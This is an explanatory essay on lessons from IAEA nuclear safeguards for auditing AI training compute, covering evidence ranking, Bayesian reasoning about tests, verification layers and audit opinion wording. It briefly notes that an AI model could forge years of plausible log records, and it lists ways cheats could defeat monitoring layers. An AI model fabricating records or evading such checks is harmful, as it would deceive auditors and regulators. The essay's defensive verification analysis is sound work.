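The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s. Its work is the longest test of whether outsiders can verify past or hidden conduct through records, seals, cameras and visits. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. The checks on these declarations are called safeguards.

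Inspectors also concluded that a declaration could be "correct" without being complete. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the US national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall debating the question in the early 1990s.

### Balancing the books at a large plant

Material accounting works like a shop's stocktake. The operator measures the plutonium or uranium on site at the start and end of a period, and everything that enters or leaves in between:

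unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and physical inventories should be zero in a store of complete fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the pipes.

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. It should have 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 = 600 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for in its records. This is five times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

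But the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent when such a plant balances its material accounts, or 80 kg here. A plant with nothing missing would therefore still show a shortfall of 40 kg or more in about three years out of ten. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

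Balancing the plutonium accounts every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. The standard error on one month's plutonium is about 6.7 kg, so inspectors would have a 33 percent chance of noticing 8 kg missing in that month. However, a plant with no theft would then have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, and a thief could still take 0.7 kg a month. These figures also hold only if each month's errors are independent, but a scale that always reads slightly low would cause the same error every month.

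### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For uranium, this amount depends on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope U-235 above the 0.7 percent found in nature. High enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 percent U-235.

The table combines these quantities with the IAEA's estimates of how long it would take to make bomb components. The last column gives the IAEA's goals, from its 2001 glossary, for how quickly to detect a sudden removal.

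| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in HEU | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or HEU compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent U-235 | 75 kg of U-235, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

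The goals can be longer in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Even the one-month goal is too long for metal, because a country that removed HEU metal the day after an inspection could have the components ready about three weeks before the next one.

### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on every visit, so after measuring a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. The simplest seals have a unique number and pattern of markings, and inspectors replace them after one use. Electronic seals monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors cover places where someone could move material, and some send their data to the IAEA continuously.

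If the seal is intact, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA also requires inspectors to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because a thief could drill through the back of a box and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have broken it in an emergency. Inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. They can also seal material they haven't yet measured, to stop anyone from moving it in the meantime.

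Seals, like hash commitments, can show that nothing has changed since the inspector's visit, but they can't correct a mistake in the first measurement or reveal an undeclared container.

### South Africa's closed enrichment plant

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included the melted-down HEU from the weapons, but South Africa did not mention its origin. The IAEA's member countries had asked the agency to check that the list was complete. To do so, inspectors had to work out how much HEU a pilot plant had produced between 1978 and 1989, although the plant had closed before they arrived.

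The inspectors first tried to account for all the U-235 that had passed through the plant. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, called tails, and the U-235 in the two should add up to the U-235 that went in. The plant's staff had measured the enriched uranium carefully but the tails only roughly, because depleted uranium was worth little.

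Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much uncertainty in the tails measurements mattered. The plant had produced about 370,643 kg of tails with an average of 0.456 percent U-235 and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. The tails therefore contained about 1,690 kg of U-235, with a standard error of 263 kg. South Africa itself had published an uncertainty of 526 kg, which is two standard errors. That is 21 significant quantities, and about four-fifths of the 659 kg of U-235 that Cochran estimated was in the declared HEU.

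South Africa said the discrepancy was less than a fifth of this uncertainty. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg of U-235 was unaccounted for, enough for about two bombs of the South African type. A gap of less than half a standard error could easily come from the poor measurements but could also be a hidden stock. Inspectors could not have reliably detected even a stock several times larger from the balance alone.

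### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

The inspectors therefore relied heavily on the plant's operating records. South Africa at first provided only some of them. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team asked for more and received accounts, records of transfers, the operator's past calculations of missing material, and electricity use from 1980 onward. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the records it provided went back to the mid-1970s.

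Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, so a plant that secretly made extra HEU should have used more power than its declared output required. The team compared electricity use with records of the uranium entering and leaving the plant and of which parts of the plant were working. They checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production had changed. Shutdowns also needed checking, because an operator could claim a plant was broken while it was producing HEU. An accident had stopped HEU production from August 1979 to July 1981, and the electricity data covered most of that time.

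In the PNNL interviews, former inspectors recall that samples of South Africa's records were taken to the FBI and agencies in other countries to check for forgery. The agencies tested the ink and paper and all arrived at the same dates. One inspector, who rebuilt the plant's history with a hand calculator, came to recognise the habits of individual record keepers and thought nobody could have faked them.

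The inspectors never saw the shipping documents for South Africa's imported uranium, some of which had gone into the pilot plant, because the country kept the names of its foreign suppliers confidential. They also had to estimate the uranium in thousands of waste drums. It was hard to take a proper random sample because some drums were behind many others.

In September 1992, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the list of material was incomplete. It also reported apparent discrepancies in the U-235 balances of the pilot plant and a larger plant that made low enriched uranium for power stations.

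The team made four more visits and examined thousands of records. It also received old technical reports about chemical losses that had affected the pilot plant's output. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says that clarifications from the operator and a closer look at the records substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The team calculated how much HEU the plant could have produced and found this consistent with the declared amount. The IAEA did not publish the size of the pilot plant's remaining discrepancy. It had given the larger plant lower priority, and the discrepancy there was still unresolved.

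The investigation took 21 months, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation. The IAEA made 22 inspection missions to the country over roughly the same period, though many were also for routine safeguards.

### What changed when South Africa admitted to the weapons

President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993, one day after officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents. The inspectors now had to check that the weapons were gone and that all the HEU from them was on the list. They interviewed the programme's main staff, compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each weapon, and compared the HEU accounts of the weapons builder with those of its supplier.

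The IAEA chose its words according to the evidence:

| Question | Evidence | The IAEA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Was the list of material complete? (1992) | Records that agreed with each other, but gaps in the U-235 balances | "found no evidence" that it was incomplete |
| Was the pilot plant's declared HEU consistent with what it could have made? (1993) | Thousands more records and a calculation of capacity | "reasonable to conclude" that it was |
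| Had the weapons builder returned all the HEU? (1993) | Transfer records from both organisations | The audit "indicated" that it had |
| Was natural or depleted uranium missing? (1993) | No records of transfers to the programme | "no indication" that substantial amounts were |

A finding of "no evidence" can be true and still give readers little information. In 1992 the inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had drilled two test shafts at the site. Stumpf says workers put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987. This was probably the building the inspectors saw.

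The conclusion about HEU held up better. The disclosure explained why South Africa had made so much of it, and the IAEA found that the amount was consistent with the declared size of the weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, recalls that they already thought there was more HEU than a research reactor needed for fuel, the only declared use for uranium at that enrichment.

Cochran still wanted someone to measure the tails more accurately, and he pointed out that a better measurement could increase the discrepancy as well as reduce it. He did not have the inspectors' access to the operating records, so his doubts don't show that their conclusion was wrong. But outsiders had to trust the inspectors, because neither the records nor the final figures were public.

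### The programme inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had also joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha during the 1980s. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing machines that enrich uranium with large magnets, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Routine inspections were limited to agreed points in the declared facilities, so inspectors could account for all the reactor fuel without discovering this work.

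After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights in Iraq, and they uncovered the enrichment programme within months. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel and build a bomb before the IAEA could stop it. The war interrupted this plan. Material accounting might have revealed the removal of the fuel, but perhaps too late.

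The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections elsewhere in a country, but it needed some idea of where to look. Stumpf says such requests easily became confrontational. South Africa instead invited inspectors to visit any place at any time, "within reason".

### The powers added by the Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign on top of their ordinary safeguards agreement. It adds three main powers:

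- **Wider declarations.** Countries must also report uranium mines, all buildings on nuclear sites, research on making nuclear fuel even if it uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment.
- **Access at short notice.** Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, or 24 hours' notice otherwise. They can also visit certain places elsewhere.
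- **Environmental samples.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces or collect soil and water at places they choose, then test them for traces of nuclear material.

Under these rules, Iraq would have had to list the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to enter them and take samples. The protocol is less useful for finding a separate site that nobody suspects.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA concludes less about countries that haven't accepted it. For 2021, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In another 60 countries with the protocol, it was still checking for possible undeclared material and concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use. It reached the same limited conclusion for 45 countries with full safeguards agreements but no protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's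 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan is narrower still, covering only the particular items under safeguards.

### What carries over to computing

An auditor can count AI chips the way inspectors count fuel assemblies. The chips a developer bought, minus those it sold or scrapped, should equal the chips in its buildings, and even one missing chip needs an explanation. Chip-hours are more like powder in a large plant, because some are always hard to account for. As in the plutonium example, the same percentage error can hide a larger amount at a larger site. An efficient run of 10^25 FLOP took about 2 percent of the available chip-hours in the earlier example with 100,000 chips, but it would take only 0.2 percent with a million chips.

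The biggest difference between nuclear inspections and AI audits is that past computation leaves no material to measure. Inspectors who doubted South Africa's records could still measure its highly enriched uranium and sample the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors found traces showing that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. If a developer ran its chips for a month in 2024 without declaring it and kept no logs, an auditor can't now measure what the chips computed.

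AI auditors therefore depend even more on records made at the time. The South African case suggests keeping ordinary operating data as well as the official accounts. For a data centre, that could mean keeping repair tickets, cooling data and network fault reports alongside the scheduler logs and power readings. A developer that wanted to disguise a month of training as downtime would have to make all these records agree. The inspectors' method of calculating how much a plant could have produced also works for chips, and it is the basis of compute accounting.

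Dating the records is harder because a digital log has no ink to test, and an AI model could probably write years of convincing entries, including the habits of invented engineers. Daily fingerprints would partly replace the laboratory tests used on South Africa's paper records, but only if the developer starts lodging them before anyone has a reason to doubt it. South Africa's records also survived largely by luck, which is a reason to agree on a long retention period in advance.

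The lesson from Iraq applies almost unchanged to AI audits. If the developer chooses which clusters and projects the auditor may examine, the records for those can be fully consistent while another team in the same building trains a model the auditor never sees. An auditor needs the right to inspect any cluster, account or project folder at short notice, including those the developer says are irrelevant. To decide where to look, the auditor could compare chipmakers' sales lists with the developer's inventory, much as the IAEA can compare a seller's export report with the buyer's declaration under the Additional Protocol.

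## Weighing the evidence and wording the audit opinion

As IAEA inspectors in South Africa saw more records, the agency's wording became firmer, from "found no evidence" of a gap to "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent. An auditor of AI training has to make the same kind of judgement from logs, bills, meter readings, replays and interviews. This evidence varies greatly in strength, and several pieces that seem to confirm each other may all come from one file.

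### Ranking the evidence

The auditor can ask who produced a piece of evidence, whether the developer could have changed it after the audit began, and whether it can be checked against anything outside the developer's control. Similarly, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above the company's own files, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that comes through someone else, and originals above copies.

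For a claim about training compute, a reasonable order from strongest to weakest is:

| Evidence | Who produced it | Could the developer change it later? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of randomly chosen segments | The auditor, from the developer's files | No, if it lodged fingerprints during the run | The replay itself |
| Cloud company's reply, sent directly to the auditor | The cloud company | No | Payments to the cloud company |
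| Readings from a sealed power meter | Whoever installed the meter | No | The electricity supplier's bills |
| Scheduler log with daily fingerprints | The developer's software | No | Meter readings and cloud records |
| Scheduler log without fingerprints | The developer's software | Yes | Meter readings and cloud records |
| Private interviews | Employees | Yes, if they agree on a story | Records and other interviews |
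| Written statement prepared for the audit | The developer's managers | Yes | Whatever the auditor finds elsewhere |

Strong evidence can still be irrelevant, as a meter reading is to a claim about user chats.

The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Fifty charts drawn from one scheduler log are no more reliable than the log itself. If the developer passes on a cloud company's records in electronic form, the auditor has to find out how the developer received them, then test either the records for changes or the controls that should prevent changes. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Watching them work also has limits, because people may behave differently when observed. Embedded evaluators should allow for this.

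This ranking applies to evidence that supports the developer's claim. Evidence against the claim can be strong even when it comes from the developer, which has little reason to invent it. For example, a written instruction to an engineer to keep a run off the list should outweigh a great many log entries that show nothing wrong.

Written statements rank last as evidence, but auditors still need them. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) requires the auditor to ask the company to confirm that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must also consider whether the people signing are likely to know if this is true. If they refuse to sign, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust everything else they have provided.

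### How much a test result should change the auditor's mind

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has broken a compute limit. A test catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly raises an alarm for 5 percent of honest developers. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer broke the limit | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Developer kept to the limit | 45 | 855 | 900 |
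| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 developers with a clean result, 10 broke the limit, so a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. Of the 135 with an alarm, 90 broke the limit and 45 did not, so an alarm raises the chance to about 67 percent.

The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if guilty ÷ chance of this result if innocent)

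The old odds are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which gives 2 to 1. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Input changed | Chance of violation after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 67% |
| Starting chance of 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Starting chance of 30% | 4.3% | 89% |
| Test catches only 50% of violations | 5.5% | 53% |
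| False alarm rate of 20% | 1.4% | 33% |

For a given prior probability of a violation, a clean result's value as evidence depends mainly on the share of violations the test catches. An alarm is much weaker evidence if the test often flags honest developers.

The same method works for the sample of 299 files in the audit of Model M. If there was a 10 percent chance that 1 percent of the files contained user chats, and a 90 percent chance that none did, a clean sample lowers the first chance to about 0.5 percent. If the reader recognises disguised chats only half the time, the chance falls only to 2.4 percent. If nobody can recognise them, it stays at 10 percent.

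### Why the inputs are mostly guesses

Nobody has measured any of these three inputs well for AI audits. An auditor would want to base the starting chance on how often developers have broken similar limits, but there have been too few audits to show this. Developers that volunteer for an audit may also be more honest than the rest.

Detection rates come mostly from tests on single chips, simulated data centres or small training runs in which researchers planted faults, whereas a real cheat would adapt to the test. False alarm rates are also uncertain, because no published test covers a working data centre running many kinds of jobs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and colleagues had to judge both rates from earlier literature, 18 expert interviews and rough calculations.

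Auditors could improve these estimates by having someone plant violations for them to find, with the developer's consent, but the estimates would still be imprecise. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. In the example above, the chance of a violation after a clean result would be between 0.1 and 3.6 percent.

The IAASB says that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be expressed as a number. It therefore seems wise for an auditor to use this calculation to decide whether to do more work, but not to publish "1.2 percent" as a finding.

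### When two checks depend on the same log

Suppose two checks each miss 30 percent of violations. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same violation only 9 percent of the time (0.30 × 0.30). But if both rely on the same scheduler log and miss violations only when that log is false, they will fail together, and the pair will still miss 30 percent.

Ignoring false alarms, two clean results lower a 10 percent chance of violation to about 1 percent if the checks are independent and to 3.2 percent if they share the log. An auditor who wrongly assumed independence would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about three.

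Partial dependence is more common and almost as harmful. Suppose a false log hides 20 percent of violations from every check that relies on it, and each of those checks independently misses one in eight of the remaining violations. Each check alone misses 30 percent of all violations. Two together miss about 21 percent, and even a hundred would miss 20 percent. Only a check that doesn't use the log can find the violations it hides.

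To find such dependence, the auditor can list the files, devices and people behind each check, then ask which checks would still work if one of them were unreliable. For example, replaying a run and recalculating its FLOP from the number of tokens both rely on the developer's records, so neither would reveal a run that the developer left out. Direct replies from cloud companies might reveal such a run.

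### Testing the six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for international agreements on AI. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Flaws in the chip or its software |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | Tampering with the taps, or with the computers that analyse the data |
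| Analog sensors | Meters record power and other signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Tampering with the sensors or trusted chips, or fake data designed to pass a re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Employees reveal violations through slips or inconsistencies | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counterintelligence |

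If each of the six layers missed 30 percent of violations independently of the others, together they would miss fewer than one in a thousand. In the worst case, one weakness might defeat all three technical layers and another all three that depend on people. The six layers would then work like two independent checks and miss 9 percent of violations.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical layers share security problems, because each needs trustworthy hardware and software throughout. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are both weaker when few people know about a violation. But the layers can also protect each other, because someone who tampers with chips or meters usually needs help, and any helper could reveal it.

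Extra layers also add little if they all leave the same gap. A verifier has to confirm that work was declared accurately, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A rational cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of the first three kinds of violation but only 40 percent of hidden data centres, it has about a 40 percent chance of catching that cheat.

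One proposed defence against hidden data centres is a chip that blocks forbidden work. But someone must first find the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips without this feature, probably using satellite images and human sources. Baker and colleagues therefore count this defence as only partly independent of the other layers.

Researchers concluded in July 2025 that the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, though it is unclear how much. They expected determined cheats to get around the technical layers until research on them progresses substantially. Security features in chips have a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Insecure chips might also need replacing, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

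Network taps and sensors could work with existing chips, but someone would have to make and install up to several million of them. Researchers still need ways to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, to detect data designed to fool a re-run, and to estimate how efficiently a given workload could run. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, then attacks by the best available security experts, before anyone manufactures the equipment at scale. The power-monitoring and network-tap studies of 2026 have made progress on some of these problems, but only in laboratory tests and simulations.

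A company auditor can't draw on an intelligence agency, so for now its main sources of evidence are whistleblowers and interviews. Both depend on people who know what a training run involved. The contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini ran from 287 to 1,254 people, which gave an auditor many potential witnesses, but fewer people may have this knowledge as AI agents take over more of the work. Bills and payment records are a useful addition because they don't depend on anyone at the developer speaking up.

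### Choosing the form of opinion

Accountants call a clean opinion "unqualified" or "unmodified". If there is a problem, they choose between three other forms, as a table from the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, shows:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

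IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), Ireland's version of the standard on modified opinions, treats a problem as pervasive if it extends beyond particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the whole, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. When a compute figure is near a legal threshold, an auditor could sensibly treat a problem as pervasive if it could put the total on the other side.

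The opinions below all concern the claim that a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Model M, including the compute that helper models used to write text. The auditor has set materiality at 5 percent of that figure, or 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and is giving reasonable assurance. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

An unqualified opinion:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that it used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Model M is correct in all material respects under the attached counting rules.

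A qualified opinion:

> The developer kept no logs for the helper model that wrote some of the training text. It reports 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP for this work, but the chips involved could have performed up to 1.2 × 10^25. In our opinion, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects, except for the possible effect of the missing logs. The total could be as high as 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26.

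An adverse opinion:

> Model M started from the weights of an earlier run, but the developer left that run's compute out of its figure. Including the run's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. In our opinion, the developer's statement is materially wrong.

A disclaimer:

> The developer did not give us the scheduler logs for its second data centre, whose chips could have added as much as 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the total. We therefore do not have enough evidence to judge the developer's statement, and we give no opinion on it.

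With limited assurance, the auditor would replace the positive wording of the first two opinions with "nothing has come to our attention". The adverse opinion and the disclaimer would stay much the same. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025) contains full sample reports on sustainability claims. Its sample adverse report begins "We have conducted", while its sample disclaimer begins "We were engaged to conduct" because the auditor could not complete the work.

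Few auditors could honestly give an unqualified opinion about a leading developer today. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to take claims about compute largely on trust.

A developer with something to hide might withhold its logs to avoid an adverse opinion, since a disclaimer may sound neutral. But refusing access is also evidence of a violation. If half of guilty developers and a tenth of innocent ones would withhold the logs, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 10 percent to about 36 percent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. The accountants' rules do not allow an adverse opinion on suspicion alone, but the auditor can state prominently what the developer refused to provide and the reason it gave.

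### Scope, redactions and expiry

Readers also need to know what the opinion covers and how long they can rely on it. For Model M, the auditor could add the following terms:

| Subject | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This opinion covers every training stage of Model M up to its release on 1 October 2026, and all text that helper models wrote for it. It does not cover abandoned versions or the training of the helper models. |
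| Redactions | The developer removed the number of chips and their utilisation from the public report. We saw both, and our opinion depends on them. |
| Company statements | We relied on the developer's word that its list of subsidiaries is complete. We checked its other important statements against outside records. |
| Expiry | This opinion lapses if the developer adds more than 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Model M, or if anyone finds a data centre, cloud account or training run missing from our list. |

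The redaction note follows METR's practice of telling readers which important evidence they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The full report would go to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to a regulator.

The computation in a finished run never changes, but developers often keep training a model under the same name, so an opinion on the October version could mislead someone who reads it in December. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically after a material change, though they note there is no consensus on how large a change must be to count as material.

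Under ISAE 3000, auditors must respond appropriately if they later learn facts that might have changed their report, but they don't have to look for them. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the auditor within a few days about any event on the expiry list. A report on AI training should also include a warning similar to the one in the IAASB's sample reports, that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error because fraud can involve collusion, forgery and deliberate omissions.

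### Handling an anomaly

Suppose a meter shows 2,000 chips drawing power in the regular rhythm of training for nine days, while the scheduler lists them as idle. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 60 percent utilisation, they could have performed about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is only about 1 percent of Model M's total, but the same thing every month for a year would come to 14 percent. The auditor could proceed as follows:

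1. **Preserve the records.** Before asking anyone about the chips, the auditor copies the logs, meter readings and repair tickets, and has the developer suspend all automatic deletion. A general order to stop deleting files doesn't reveal what the auditor has noticed.
2. **Look for an innocent explanation.** Engineers may have been stress-testing repaired chips. If so, there should be repair tickets from before the test, and the chips should have read little training data and saved no checkpoints. The auditor writes down these predictions first, then asks two engineers separately.
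3. **Widen the sample.** The auditor checks the same chips in other months and a random selection of other chips. If the scheduler was wrong about these chips, the auditor also has to reconsider every other finding that relied on it.
4. **Escalate.** If the explanation fails, the auditor takes the matter to the board committee and asks for deeper access, such as permission to read the code. If the developer refuses, the auditor can modify the opinion or withdraw, and can inform a regulator where the law or contract allows it.

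Baker and colleagues describe similar steps for governments: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties. A company auditor can't order a shutdown, which would be very expensive if the alarm were false. Partial penalties are meant to deter a country from spreading a violation over many incidents that each look ambiguous. An auditor can guard against the same tactic by keeping a running total of the compute that unresolved anomalies could represent.

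An auditor shouldn't dismiss an alarm because of one clean result. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of a violation to 67 percent. A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise it to 97 percent if it also gave an alarm. If the second test was clean, the chance would fall to 17 percent, still higher than the 10 percent the auditor started with.

Even when the explanation holds up, the auditor should keep a record of the anomaly. The IAASB requires auditors to document how they dealt with any information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter.

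### Do audits reward good paperwork?

A developer with perfect logs and a well-hidden training run may get a clean opinion, while an honest developer with messy files gets a disclaimer. Developers would then have more reason to hire people to write documents than to behave well. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target, and warn that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking. They also note that standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months. But if standards are too loose, developers can shop around for a lenient auditor.

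Brundage and colleagues propose, in part, that auditors test a developer's conduct directly. To check a chat filter, for example, auditors would re-run it rather than just ask for the filtering policy and a signed approval. They can also repeat the developer's safety tests, replay a segment of training or arrive unannounced. The researchers also want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected, so that a developer can't prepare only for a known list of questions.

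This answers much of the objection, but an honest developer that failed to keep its checkpoints will still do badly. That seems partly fair, because an auditor often can't tell a file that nobody kept from one that somebody destroyed. Developers can also learn to pass tests of conduct, so auditors should vary the tests and keep some details secret.

For each important part of a claim, the auditor should include at least one test that a developer would probably fail if it had misbehaved but had perfect paperwork. If there is no such test, the auditor should state in the opinion that it covers only the records.
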